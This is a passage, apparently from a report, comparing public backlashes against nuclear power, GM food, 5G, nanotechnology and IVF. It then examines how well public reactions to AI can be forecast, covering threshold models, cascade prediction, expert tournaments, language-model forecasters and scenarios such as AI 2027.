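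In polls from 2013 onwards, only about 30 percent of Japanese respondents supported restarting the country's nuclear reactors. Support reached 38 percent in 2022 and 51 percent in February 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, and 81 percent of respondents said energy costs had become a greater burden. Restarts lagged behind support, and only 14 of 33 operable reactors had restarted by the start of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). That January, Fukushima's operator began restarting its first reactor since the disaster, but suspended the work within hours when an alarm sounded.

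Support for nuclear power in polls depends heavily on the wording of the question. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* describes a 1999 Associated Press poll in which 45 percent of Americans supported using nuclear power. Rosa cites another poll from that year in which only 26 percent favoured building more plants. Many people apparently accept existing reactors but don't want new ones.

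### Genetically modified food in Britain and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly. Britons and Americans encountered many of the same GM products in the mid-1990s, so the products alone can't explain why the British rejected them and Americans kept eating them.

Britain had just been through a series of food scares. In 1988 a health minister said that salmonella affected most of the country's egg production, and egg sales collapsed. In 1990, as "mad cow disease" (BSE) spread through British herds, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera to show that beef was safe. Then in March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably given ten young people a fatal brain disease. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but had been so anxious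 to prevent panic that the public felt betrayed.

GM food succeeded in Britain at first. In February 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary brands, and sold well. That autumn, shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya was an ingredient in a large share of processed foods, and the packets did not have to mention the modification. Shoppers who had been free to refuse the tomato paste had no practical way to avoid the soya.

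In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company behind the GM soya, spent about £1 million on newspaper advertisements to win over the British public. The advertisements presented GM food as safe and useful, invited readers to hear other opinions, and gave contact details for critics such as Greenpeace. The Advertising Standards Authority later upheld several complaints about the advertisements' claims. In the autumn of 1998 Greenpeace obtained a memo in which Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described an "ongoing collapse of public support" for GM food in Britain. In 1999 the company's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that Monsanto had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

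The memo shows that the campaign failed to stop the decline, but not that the campaign caused it. Prince Charles attacked GM food in a newspaper article the same June, and in August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food". Supermarkets competed to remove GM ingredients from their own brands in 1999. Monsanto had no comparison region where it ran no advertisements, so nobody can separate the effect of the advertisements from that of other events that year.

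In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with hundreds of local meetings and a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. Eighty-six percent said they would be unhappy to eat GM food, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, whereas Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues surveyed a representative sample that same summer and reported the results in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005). Only about 36 percent of that sample opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and most of the rest took neither side.

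To allow for this, the organisers also recruited 77 people with no strong interest in the subject, who met twice, two weeks apart, and read about it in between. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses, but their worries about the risks generally hardened. In 2004 the government approved one GM maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks.

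In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that most genetically modified (GM) foods needed no special label. For years, surveys found that most Americans did not think they had ever eaten GM food, though much of the food they bought contained GM ingredients. In 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but no national boycott of GM food followed.

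George Gaskell and colleagues compared the European and American publics in *Worlds Apart?* (1999). Europeans knew at least as much about basic genetics as Americans, but they trusted their regulators less, and more of them believed alarming falsehoods, such as the claim that eating GM fruit could alter a person's genes. BSE is an obvious reason for the distrust in Britain, but it can't be the whole explanation for Europe, because Austria had no BSE crisis of its own when 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997.

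The American case also suggests that familiarity with a technology does not always lead people to accept it. In 2018, more than twenty years after GM soya went on sale, 49 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that GM foods were worse for health than other foods, up from 39 percent two years earlier. Americans seem to have accepted GM foods partly because they did not notice them, and this acceptance showed more in what they bought than in what they believed.

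### The theory that 5G caused COVID-19

The claim that 5G caused COVID-19 appeared early in 2020, when people saw a frightening new disease and, in some places, new phone masts. No accident had preceded it. *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’* (Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe, 2020) traces the claim's first public appearance on Facebook to a French conspiracy blog on 20 January, which said that Wuhan had just begun a large 5G rollout. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* (Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar claim appeared on Twitter the next day.

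The theory linking 5G to COVID-19 grew out of an older campaign. Of the first 37 Twitter accounts to make the link, 27 had spoken out against both vaccines and 5G. *Conspiracy in the Time of Corona* (Shahsavari, Tangherlini and colleagues, 2020) describes such theories as new combinations of existing stories, which spread when trustworthy information is scarce. Some believers said that 5G weakened the immune system, while others said that the radiation itself was the disease and the virus was a cover story. They blamed Bill Gates, Huawei, the United Nations and many others.

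Some people profited from the fear of 5G. A British company sold a USB stick as a "5G Bioshield" for about $350, and a YouTube channel had been advertising similar devices since October 2019. Critics of the theory also helped spread it. When the singer Keri Hilson endorsed the theory on 16 March, news and entertainment sites mocked her but repeated her words on Facebook pages with at least 39 million followers in total.

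The attacks on masts began in earnest on the weekend of 3 April, just after several popular videos promoted the theory. Britain had 77 arson attacks by 7 May and 121 by 2 July, so the rate fell from about 2.3 a day in the first five weeks to about 0.8 a day in the next eight. One fire hit a mast serving an emergency hospital in Birmingham. People also abused or attacked telecoms workers in 273 reported incidents, most of them minor. Nobody could opt out of living near a mast, and anyone who believed that masts were killing people had a reason to act quickly.

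Officials and scientists called the theory dangerous nonsense. On 5 April YouTube announced a ban on videos promoting it, and on 22 April Twitter banned calls for attacks. But attacks continued for months, and banned videos remained on smaller sites such as BitChute, which people could reach through links on Twitter.

Twitter gives a poor picture of how many people believed the theory. In *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory*, Ahmed, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2020) classified 233 tweets from the week before the attacks drew wide attention. They found that 34.8 percent supported the link, 32.2 percent denounced or mocked it, and the rest were neutral. These figures don't fit their conclusion that "only a handful of users genuinely believed" the theory, since about a third of the tweets supported it and, with a margin of error of about 6 points, supporters and critics were roughly level.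 The sample also left out retweets, and Langguth and colleagues found that false posts about 5G got far more retweets than other posts mentioning 5G.

Even so, the claim made up a tiny share of tweets about COVID-19. Langguth and colleagues' software flagged about 135,000 of 2.2 billion tweets and retweets, or one in 16,000. Most of the surge on Twitter came after the first fires, as people reacted to the news.

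Surveys produced different estimates of belief because their answer options differed. In a British survey from May 2020, more than 20 percent agreed at least a little that 5G caused Covid-19, but respondents had four ways to agree and only one to disagree. A Norwegian survey with balanced options found 2.4 percent agreement with a similar statement. In the British survey, 1.8 percent agreed completely. If that figure is right, roughly 950,000 of the country's 53 million adults were convinced, while there were 121 arson attacks.

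### From belief to violence

Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, tested whether believers in the 5G theory were more likely to support violence. On 10 April 2020 they surveyed 601 British people through an online panel. Participants rated five statements about 5G and COVID-19, reported how angry they felt at that moment, and read a short news report about mast fires. They then said whether the fires were justified and how likely they were to do something similar. All answers used 7-point scales.

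Belief in the theory correlated with thinking the fires were justified (0.53) and with willingness to take part (0.31). But most people rejected both the theory and the fires. The average scores were 1.93 for belief, 1.72 for justification and 1.23 for willingness, where 1 was the lowest possible.

The researchers proposed that belief makes people angry and that anger leads them to support violence, especially if they are also paranoid. Their mediation analysis did find a statistically significant path through anger, but a very small one. One extra point of belief went with 0.44 extra points of justification, of which the path through anger accounted for 0.01:

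0.01 / 0.44 ≈ 2 percent

Anger, as Jolley and Paterson measured it, therefore explained almost none of the link between belief and approval of the fires. This may be partly because they asked about anger in general, during a national lockdown, rather than anger at telephone companies. They suggest that a more specific question might reveal a stronger link to anger.

The study measured everything once, so it can't show whether belief or support for violence came first. People who already approved of attacking masts may have adopted a theory that justified it, or a general hostility to authority may have produced both. Saying that one might burn a mast is also very different from burning one. A stronger study would follow the same people over time, and an experiment could test whether reducing belief also reduces support for violence.

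The 5G theory faded faster than opposition to nuclear power or GM food, and Britain went on building 5G networks. In a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, the share of people who said they had recently come across the theory fell from 50 percent in week 3 to 15 percent in week 25 (*Covid-19 news and information*, 2020). *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* (Erokhin, Yosipof and Komendantova, 2022) also places it among the theories that peaked early in the pandemic and then sharply declined.

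### Nanotechnology, the expected "next GM"

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials on the scale of billionths of a metre. In the early 2000s it seemed likely to face the same kind of public opposition as GM food. Some writers imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they consumed the planet, a scenario called "grey goo", and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a deadly swarm of them. The campaign organisation ETC Group, which had fought GM crops, called for a moratorium in 2003, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried.

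In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip described how researchers and officials told one another that the public would soon turn against nanotechnology as it had against GM food. They often said that public opinion would follow a curve from "wow" to "yuck". Rip found that they had rarely checked these ideas against evidence about what people thought. He called their attitude "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear of nanotechnology.

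In a 2004 British survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29 percent of people had heard of nanotechnology. *Anticipating the Perceived Risk of Nanotechnologies* (2009), by Satterfield, Kandlikar and colleagues, combined 22 surveys from several countries. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk by about three to one, but more than 40 percent were unsure.

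In March 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and some went to hospital. The manufacturer recalled it, and investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles. The incident did not lead to a mass movement against nanotechnology, and companies went on to put nanomaterials in sunscreens, clothing and many other products, often without a label.

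Public support could be weak even when there was little opposition. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about half of a sample of roughly 1,800 Americans a short, balanced text on nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits. The others read nothing about either, and among them, people with different cultural values held similar views. Among those who read the text, people who valued individualism and hierarchy became more positive, while those who valued equality and community became more negative.

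In a related experiment, Kahan's team attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose apparent values differed. Participants disagreed most when the expert who seemed to share their values argued the side they were already inclined to take, and less when the experts swapped sides. So nanotechnology could perhaps have become divisive if well-known political figures had taken up the issue. But the experiments lasted only minutes and can't show that it would have.

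Scientists' fears of a backlash against nanotechnology may also have prevented one, since governments paid for safety research and public discussions partly to avoid another GM controversy. But most people had never heard of nanotechnology, so those efforts can't have reassured many people. A story about technology taking over can inspire violence even without wider public opposition. In 2011 a Mexican group that feared self-copying nanomachines sent a parcel bomb to a university near Mexico City, injuring two professors.

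### In vitro fertilisation after 1978

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Critics had warned for years that fertilising human eggs in a laboratory would produce damaged children or lead to the manufacture of people. Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the work in 1971, partly over doubts about its safety and ethics. After the birth, the public saw a healthy baby and two delighted parents.

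Most people approved almost at once. In a Gallup poll that August, 60 percent of Americans favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it. The strongest opponents were the Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups, who tried to stop the first American IVF clinic from opening in Norfolk, Virginia, but it opened in 1980. In Britain, an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and a 1990 law created a regulator to license clinics and embryo research.

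In 1995, the public learned that doctors at a fertility clinic of the University of California, Irvine, had given patients' eggs and embryos to other women without consent. The abuse was serious and the doctors had hidden it, but it did not turn Americans against IVF. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. Opinion is much more divided on destroying embryos. When Alabama's supreme court ruled in 2024 that frozen embryos counted as children, clinics stopped treatments, and within three weeks state politicians passed a law to protect the clinics.

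Anyone who disapproved of IVF could decline to use it, and the people who took the risk were the ones who hoped to benefit. Either fact could help explain why people accepted it, but so could the appeal of having a baby, which few other technologies offer.

### Why famous controversies mislead

Studies of famous controversies tend to find that the technology was unfamiliar, that scientists disagreed or sounded overconfident, and that campaigners warned of catastrophe. All of this was also true of nanotechnology, which caused little controversy. Researchers cannot tell which features matter unless they also study cases like this.

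Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies provoke a backlash and that 9 of those 10 are unfamiliar. Looking only at the controversies, unfamiliarity seems almost certain to cause trouble. But if 60 of the 90 uncontroversial technologies are also unfamiliar, the chance of a backlash against an unfamiliar one is:

9 / (9 + 60) ≈ 13 percent

These numbers are invented, but real controversies can mislead in the same way. In this example, one in eight unfamiliar technologies provoked a backlash, compared with only 1 of the 31 familiar ones. Unfamiliarity therefore still matters, but most unfamiliar technologies caused no trouble.

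The 5G case can lead to the same mistake. RAND's commentary cites it as a warning about AI and calls violence resulting from conspiracy theories "practically to be expected". People remember the 5G theory because of the cell tower fires, but Langguth and colleagues stress that it differed little from countless other false claims online, only a small fraction of which lead to harm.

The table compares the six cases on features that might explain the difference. Some entries are judgements that another reader could dispute.

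| Case | Did most people know they were exposed? | Could they refuse? | Recent breach of trust? | Obvious benefit to users? | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Lasted decades |
| GM food, Britain | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Little | Strong |
| 5G, Britain | Yes | No | Unclear | Some | Violent but brief |
| GM food, US | No | With difficulty | Unclear | Little | Limited |
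| Nanotechnology | No | Rarely | No | Some | Very small |
| IVF | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Large | Limited |

No single column separates the top three cases from the bottom three. Whether people could refuse comes closest, but Americans could not easily refuse GM food, and hardly anyone could avoid nanomaterials. Combining it with whether people knew they were exposed separates the cases better. In all three backlashes, people knew and could not easily refuse. Most Americans who ate GM food and most people who used nanomaterials didn't know, and people who disliked IVF could avoid it.

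Many people know about AI and can't easily refuse it, since they hear about it constantly and meet it in products and workplaces where they didn't ask for it. Residents who learn that a developer plans a data centre nearby are in the same position. If the pattern holds, AI is more likely to meet a backlash than nanotechnology was. But the pattern has exceptions. Britons also knew about 4G masts and couldn't refuse them, and no comparable wave of arson followed.

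Six cases are also far too few to establish a rule. If a yes-or-no feature had no connection with backlash and each answer were a coin toss, it would still separate three controversies from three quiet cases, in one direction or the other, with probability 2/2⁶, or 1 in 32. Someone who tried ten unrelated features would find at least one perfect match with probability:

1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

Combining features in pairs, as above, adds many more chances of a coincidental match. The cases also aren't independent, because the scientists who worried about nanotechnology had watched the fight over GM food, and some of the campaigners had taken part in it. A fairer test would be to list new technologies without regard to fame, record these features before anyone knew how the public would react, and then count the backlashes.

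## How well public reactions can be predicted

Whether people will react and what story they will tell are usually easier to predict than when they will react and how strongly. Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that a run of computer failures would one day start rumours of an AI attack. Events in November 2026 would have proved them right that people would react and roughly right about the story, but they would not have known when the rumours would start or how many people would believe them.

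### Whether people will react, and with what story

Some people are ready to suspect a plot after any shock, so some conspiracy theory about AI was almost certain to appear, and predicting one takes little skill. Lasting, organised opposition is harder to predict. For example, scientists expected a mass backlash against nanotechnology, but it never came.

People often build new conspiracy theories out of old ones, so the outline of a new theory is often predictable. Believers in the 5G theory blamed a new disease on phone masts, which campaigners already opposed, and the alarm over Moltbook repeated the 2017 story about chatbots with a secret language. A forecaster who knew this history could have guessed that people would suspect AI companies of spying and AI agents of conspiring.

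The details are harder to predict. Nobody could have predicted from general knowledge of conspiracy theories that a routine test of the alert system would set off a rumour about 17 November 2026. A forecaster who focused mainly on takeover stories would also have missed the strongest backlash so far, which has been about electricity bills, water and data centres.

### A riot of 100 or a riot of one

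The size of a reaction is hard to predict partly because people watch one another before they act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will.

Imagine 100 people in a square whose thresholds for rioting are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

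If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The number of rioters falls from 100 to one, although the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter notes that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

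The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Small differences in thresholds can matter even when the thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stalls at about four people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. Polls about AI ask people what they think, not how many others would have to join a protest before they did, and many people probably couldn't answer that.

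These results depend on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, made the simulated people slightly erratic. In their version, a person with threshold T joins with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. Departures are most common when L is close to T. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 45 percent chance of joining at the next step:

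1 / (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45

The chance that at least one of them joins is about 70 percent, and people with slightly higher thresholds may join early too, so the missing person no longer stops the riot for long. In the simulations, erratic behaviour removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. Sometimes a crowd with nobody willing to go first started rioting anyway, because someone acted out of character.

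This helps predict whether a large, angry public will eventually act, but it is less helpful for predicting when, because the timing may depend on one person's impulse. Neither paper tested its model on a real crowd.

### Opinions that people hide

Political revolutions have surprised even the people who led them. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was still telling close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that such surprises happen because people who dislike a government hide their opinion while the opposition looks weak.

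In Kuran's model, everyone has a private preference x between 0 (keep the government) and 1 (replace it), but in public they back one side or the other. They gain more from backing a side when more people support it, and they pay a psychological price for misrepresenting themselves. If both considerations matter equally and increase in a straight line, which simplifies the model, a person backs the opposition when:

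x + S > 1

Suppose everyone's private preference is 0.7, meaning that they would rather see the government go. If they expect 25 percent of people to oppose it openly, nobody does, but if some minor event raises that expectation to 35 percent, everybody does. People then talk openly about grievances they had concealed for years, and historians can find so many causes that the revolution looks inevitable.

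Kuran chose to study revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so his cases can't show how often hidden opinions cause a surprise. Private preferences are also hard to measure in advance, which makes his theory easier to apply after an event than to test.

Kuran's theory probably doesn't fit the American public's view of AI very well. Most people risk little by criticising AI, and they readily tell pollsters that they are worried. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and the results of the November 2026 ballots on data centres in Ohio were fairly close to those of an earlier statewide poll.

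Employees of AI companies have more reason to keep quiet, since they could lose their jobs for speaking out. In September 2026, leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, which resembles the sudden change Kuran describes. But they may already have held that view openly, or may simply have followed a popular announcement.

### The same songs in eight worlds

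Nobody can rerun November 2026 to see whether the blackout rumour would spread again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a similar test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. If a song's quality decided its success, the same songs should have been the most popular in every world.

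They did not. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity instead of at random. Success became more unequal and harder to predict.

More information about the songs or listeners would not have made the winners predictable, because every world had the same songs and similar listeners. Salganik and colleagues add that someone who saw only one world would find its winners easy to explain afterwards, because so many people appeared to agree about them.

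The experiment tested songs rather than conspiracy theories, and participants couldn't discuss the songs with one another. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which would make success even less predictable. But a real event such as a bank failure reaches everyone at once and could push every "world" in the same direction.

Salganik and Watts then tested the effect of false counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They reversed the songs' apparent popularity and let 12,207 people listen and download. Most songs that seemed popular became popular, and most that seemed unpopular became unpopular, though the very best songs tended to recover. Someone forecasting the spread of an AI rumour would therefore also have to guess who might fake its popularity and when.

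### Once a story has started to spread

Much of a post's later spread can be predicted from its early growth. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 Facebook photos that had each been reshared at least five times. Their software used the first five reshares to predict whether a photo would reach ten, as about half did. It was right 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

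Speed was the most useful clue. The software was right 78.0 percent of the time using only the timing of reshares and views, but 55.8 percent using only the photo's content and caption. The researchers also tested it on identical photos uploaded by different people. Among ten copies of the same photo, the software picked the one that would spread furthest 49.7 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The copies had the same content, so differences in how far they spread had to come from who shared them and when.

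Reaching ten reshares is a long way from going viral. In this dataset, roughly half of the photos that reached any given size went on to double it. A photo with five reshares needs ten doublings to reach 5,120, and its chance of getting there is about:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

Even a photo that was certain to reach ten reshares would have only about a 1 in 500 chance. The software's predictions did improve as a photo spread, and were more accurate about whether 25 reshares would become 50 than about whether five would become ten. But predicting whether a photo's reshares will double is very different from predicting how many it will get in total.

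Predicting success before anyone has shared a post is harder still. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, predicting how many retweets each of 852 million tweets from February 2015 that contained links would get. Their best model explained 48 percent of the variation. The content of the tweets and links explained less than 5 percent, while the tweeter's past success alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

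It is therefore easier to predict whose posts will attract attention than which content will. For example, people could have predicted that a post by Elon Musk about Moltbook would spread widely, but not which screenshots he would notice.

Martin and colleagues also simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts, giving each post its own reproduction number. Small errors in estimating that number made their forecasts much worse. In the branching model, a forecaster who estimates 0.90 when the true number is 0.98 underestimates the average cascade size by a factor of five.

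Both datasets are more than ten years old and cover ordinary photos and links. Recommendation algorithms now show people far more posts by strangers, so an author's following may matter less. Watching early growth probably still improves predictions. Someone counting posts on the second day of Microsoft's outage could have made a better guess about the third day than anyone could have a week earlier.

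### Social scientists against simple rules

Expertise helps surprisingly little in predicting how public attitudes will change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two tournaments led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann. Teams of social scientists received monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias, then predicted how these measures would change over the coming months.

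The researchers compared these predictions with three simple rules. One used the average of past values, one continued the past trend in a straight line, and one was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those seen before.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Past data supplied | 39 months | 45 months |
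| Period forecast | May 2020–April 2021 | November 2020–April 2021 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made forecasts, and on average the scientists were no more accurate than the public. The scientists did better on four of the twelve measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation. In the second tournament, the scientists' errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight-line rule.

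Teams did slightly better if their members had published on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones, and teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone.

The pandemic made this an unusually difficult test. Several measures jumped in the first months and then drifted back towards their old levels, so the scientists' errors in the first tournament were larger for the first six months than for the last six. But forecasting public reactions to AI has the same problem, because the months after a shock are the most important ones to predict.

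Pew asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. A forecaster who always predicted that the next result would match the last would have been off by 1, 14, 1, 1 and 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2026. This rule would have worked well except in 2023, the only year when opinion changed much. It would have done even worse on local data centres, where opposition in Heatmap's polls rose by 29 points in nine months. Gregory Ferenstein, who ran a poll on AI with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly."

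### Asking language models

To help with forecasts, researchers can have a language model play thousands of survey respondents and then add up the answers, or they can ask it directly what an experiment will find.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the first method on a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment gave participants one of 11 messages or exercises, or none, and measured their beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to do something for the environment. Li and Ji gave three models a profile of each participant and had them predict these results on scales of 0 to 100.

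The models' simulations of individual people's scores were off by 24 to 26 points on average. Two ordinary statistical formulas fitted to real participants' data did only slightly better, at 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the formulas' error.

When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar people, their predictions of individual answers improved, but their estimates of the messages' effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. The worst case was Claude 3 Haiku's estimate of the effect on action, where the average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

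Action was the hardest thing to predict, partly because the models overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among real participants, 0.39 among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and 0.75 when the researchers told the model to reason from values to behaviour. Such a model could greatly overestimate how ready a worried public is to protest.

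These were small, old models. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used the second method with much newer ones. She gave them the plans that economists had filed before finishing their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments, and had them predict the results without searching the web. She used only results that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen them.

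GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions about results from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small compared with the 0.59 increase in conspiracy belief caused by a description of an autonomous shopping app. It also gave a range for each prediction, and the true result fell within that range about as often as it should. The ranges were wider for results that were harder to predict.

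The model's predictions were this accurate partly because most effects in economics are small. Vivalt reports a mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, of 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0400 for a rule that always predicts no effect. Their square roots give a typical error of about 0.15 standard deviations for the model, compared with a typical effect of 0.20. The model clearly beat the rule but still made some large mistakes, mostly on a few papers.

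The two studies used different models, subjects and methods, so they can't show whether asking a model directly is better than having it simulate people. They do suggest that a current model could help a company guess how a particular description of its product would affect the average reader. Vivalt also cites evidence that AI now beats people at forecasting geopolitical events. But predicting a backlash requires guessing what the next shock will be and who will respond to it, whereas an experiment has a known treatment and a fixed date for measuring the result.

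### How forecasts about AI have done

In June 2023, Douglas Yeung argued in a RAND commentary that AI was "ready-made for conspiratorial thinking". He wrote that violence from conspiracy theories was "practically to be expected", and that it was easy to imagine Russia or China spreading sinister stories about American AI.

Yeung was right about the conspiracy theories, as the rumours of November 2026 show. His forecast of violence is harder to judge, because no reporting links the San Francisco or Indianapolis attack of April 2026 to a conspiracy theory. The accounts that OpenAI banned that June, which were probably Chinese, wrote about electricity bills, not sinister machines. The forecast could still come true, but nothing could prove it wrong, because Yeung gave no date, no number and no rule for deciding what counts as violence caused by a conspiracy theory.

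*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is much more specific. It describes 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, as people fear for their jobs. This prediction could prove false, and we can check it at the end of December 2026. Street protests have taken place, as the scenario predicted, but the ones the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes were against data centres and took place in dozens of states.

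The scenario also has 20 percent of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. In a poll from May and June 2026, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, so opinion would have to change a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't give odds for either detail. A long scenario will get many details wrong even if its general direction is right, so if the protest doesn't happen, that would be only weak evidence against the rest.

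AI executives expected their technology to become popular by improving people's lives, according to To Vima. It hasn't become popular so far. Pew's measure of concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and in Annenberg's summer survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected AI to help than to harm. But the expectation is too vague to be proven wrong, because executives can always say that people haven't used AI for long enough.

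Annenberg's figures do allow a rough test of how much wider use could achieve. About 21 percent of people had not used AI in the past month, 34 percent were heavy users, and the remaining 45 percent were light users. The shares expecting AI to affect the country badly were 54, 29 and 40 percent respectively. Suppose, generously, that use itself causes these differences and that every non-user becomes a light user. The share of pessimists would then be:

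0.66 × 40 + 0.34 × 29 ≈ 36 percent

That is only 3 points below the actual 39 percent. Even if everyone became a heavy user, 29 percent would still be pessimistic, more than the 18 percent who expected a good effect in that survey.

In spring 2026, Dylan Patel, head of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, predicted large-scale protests against OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months. He named the targets and gave a rough deadline, which is more than Yeung or the executives did. But he didn't define "large-scale", and it is unclear whether protests against data centres, which AI companies depend on, should count.

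### Forecasts that could fail

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket avoid much of this vagueness by giving each question a deadline and a rule for settling it. One question could be whether at least 56 percent of Americans will say they are more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2027 survey, up from 52 percent in 2026. Concern has risen by 4 points or more only once in the last five surveys, so 20 percent is a reasonable starting probability. A forecaster could then adjust it for recent events.

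The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone had said 20 percent before each of those five surveys, their average score would have been:

(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16

Always giving a rise a 0 percent chance would have scored 0.20, and always giving it 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The forecaster who always said 20 percent has an unfair advantage, because that estimate comes from the same five surveys. Five questions are also too few to separate skill from luck. To show that they can predict public reactions to AI, a forecaster would need to answer dozens of questions like this one, about protests and blocked projects as well as polls, and publish the probabilities beforehand.

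## Correcting false stories about AI

Nobody can reliably forecast which false stories about AI will spread, so most corrections come after people have heard the story. Psychologists call this debunking. A correction succeeds only if it reaches the people who heard the story, they believe it, and it offers another explanation in place of the false one.

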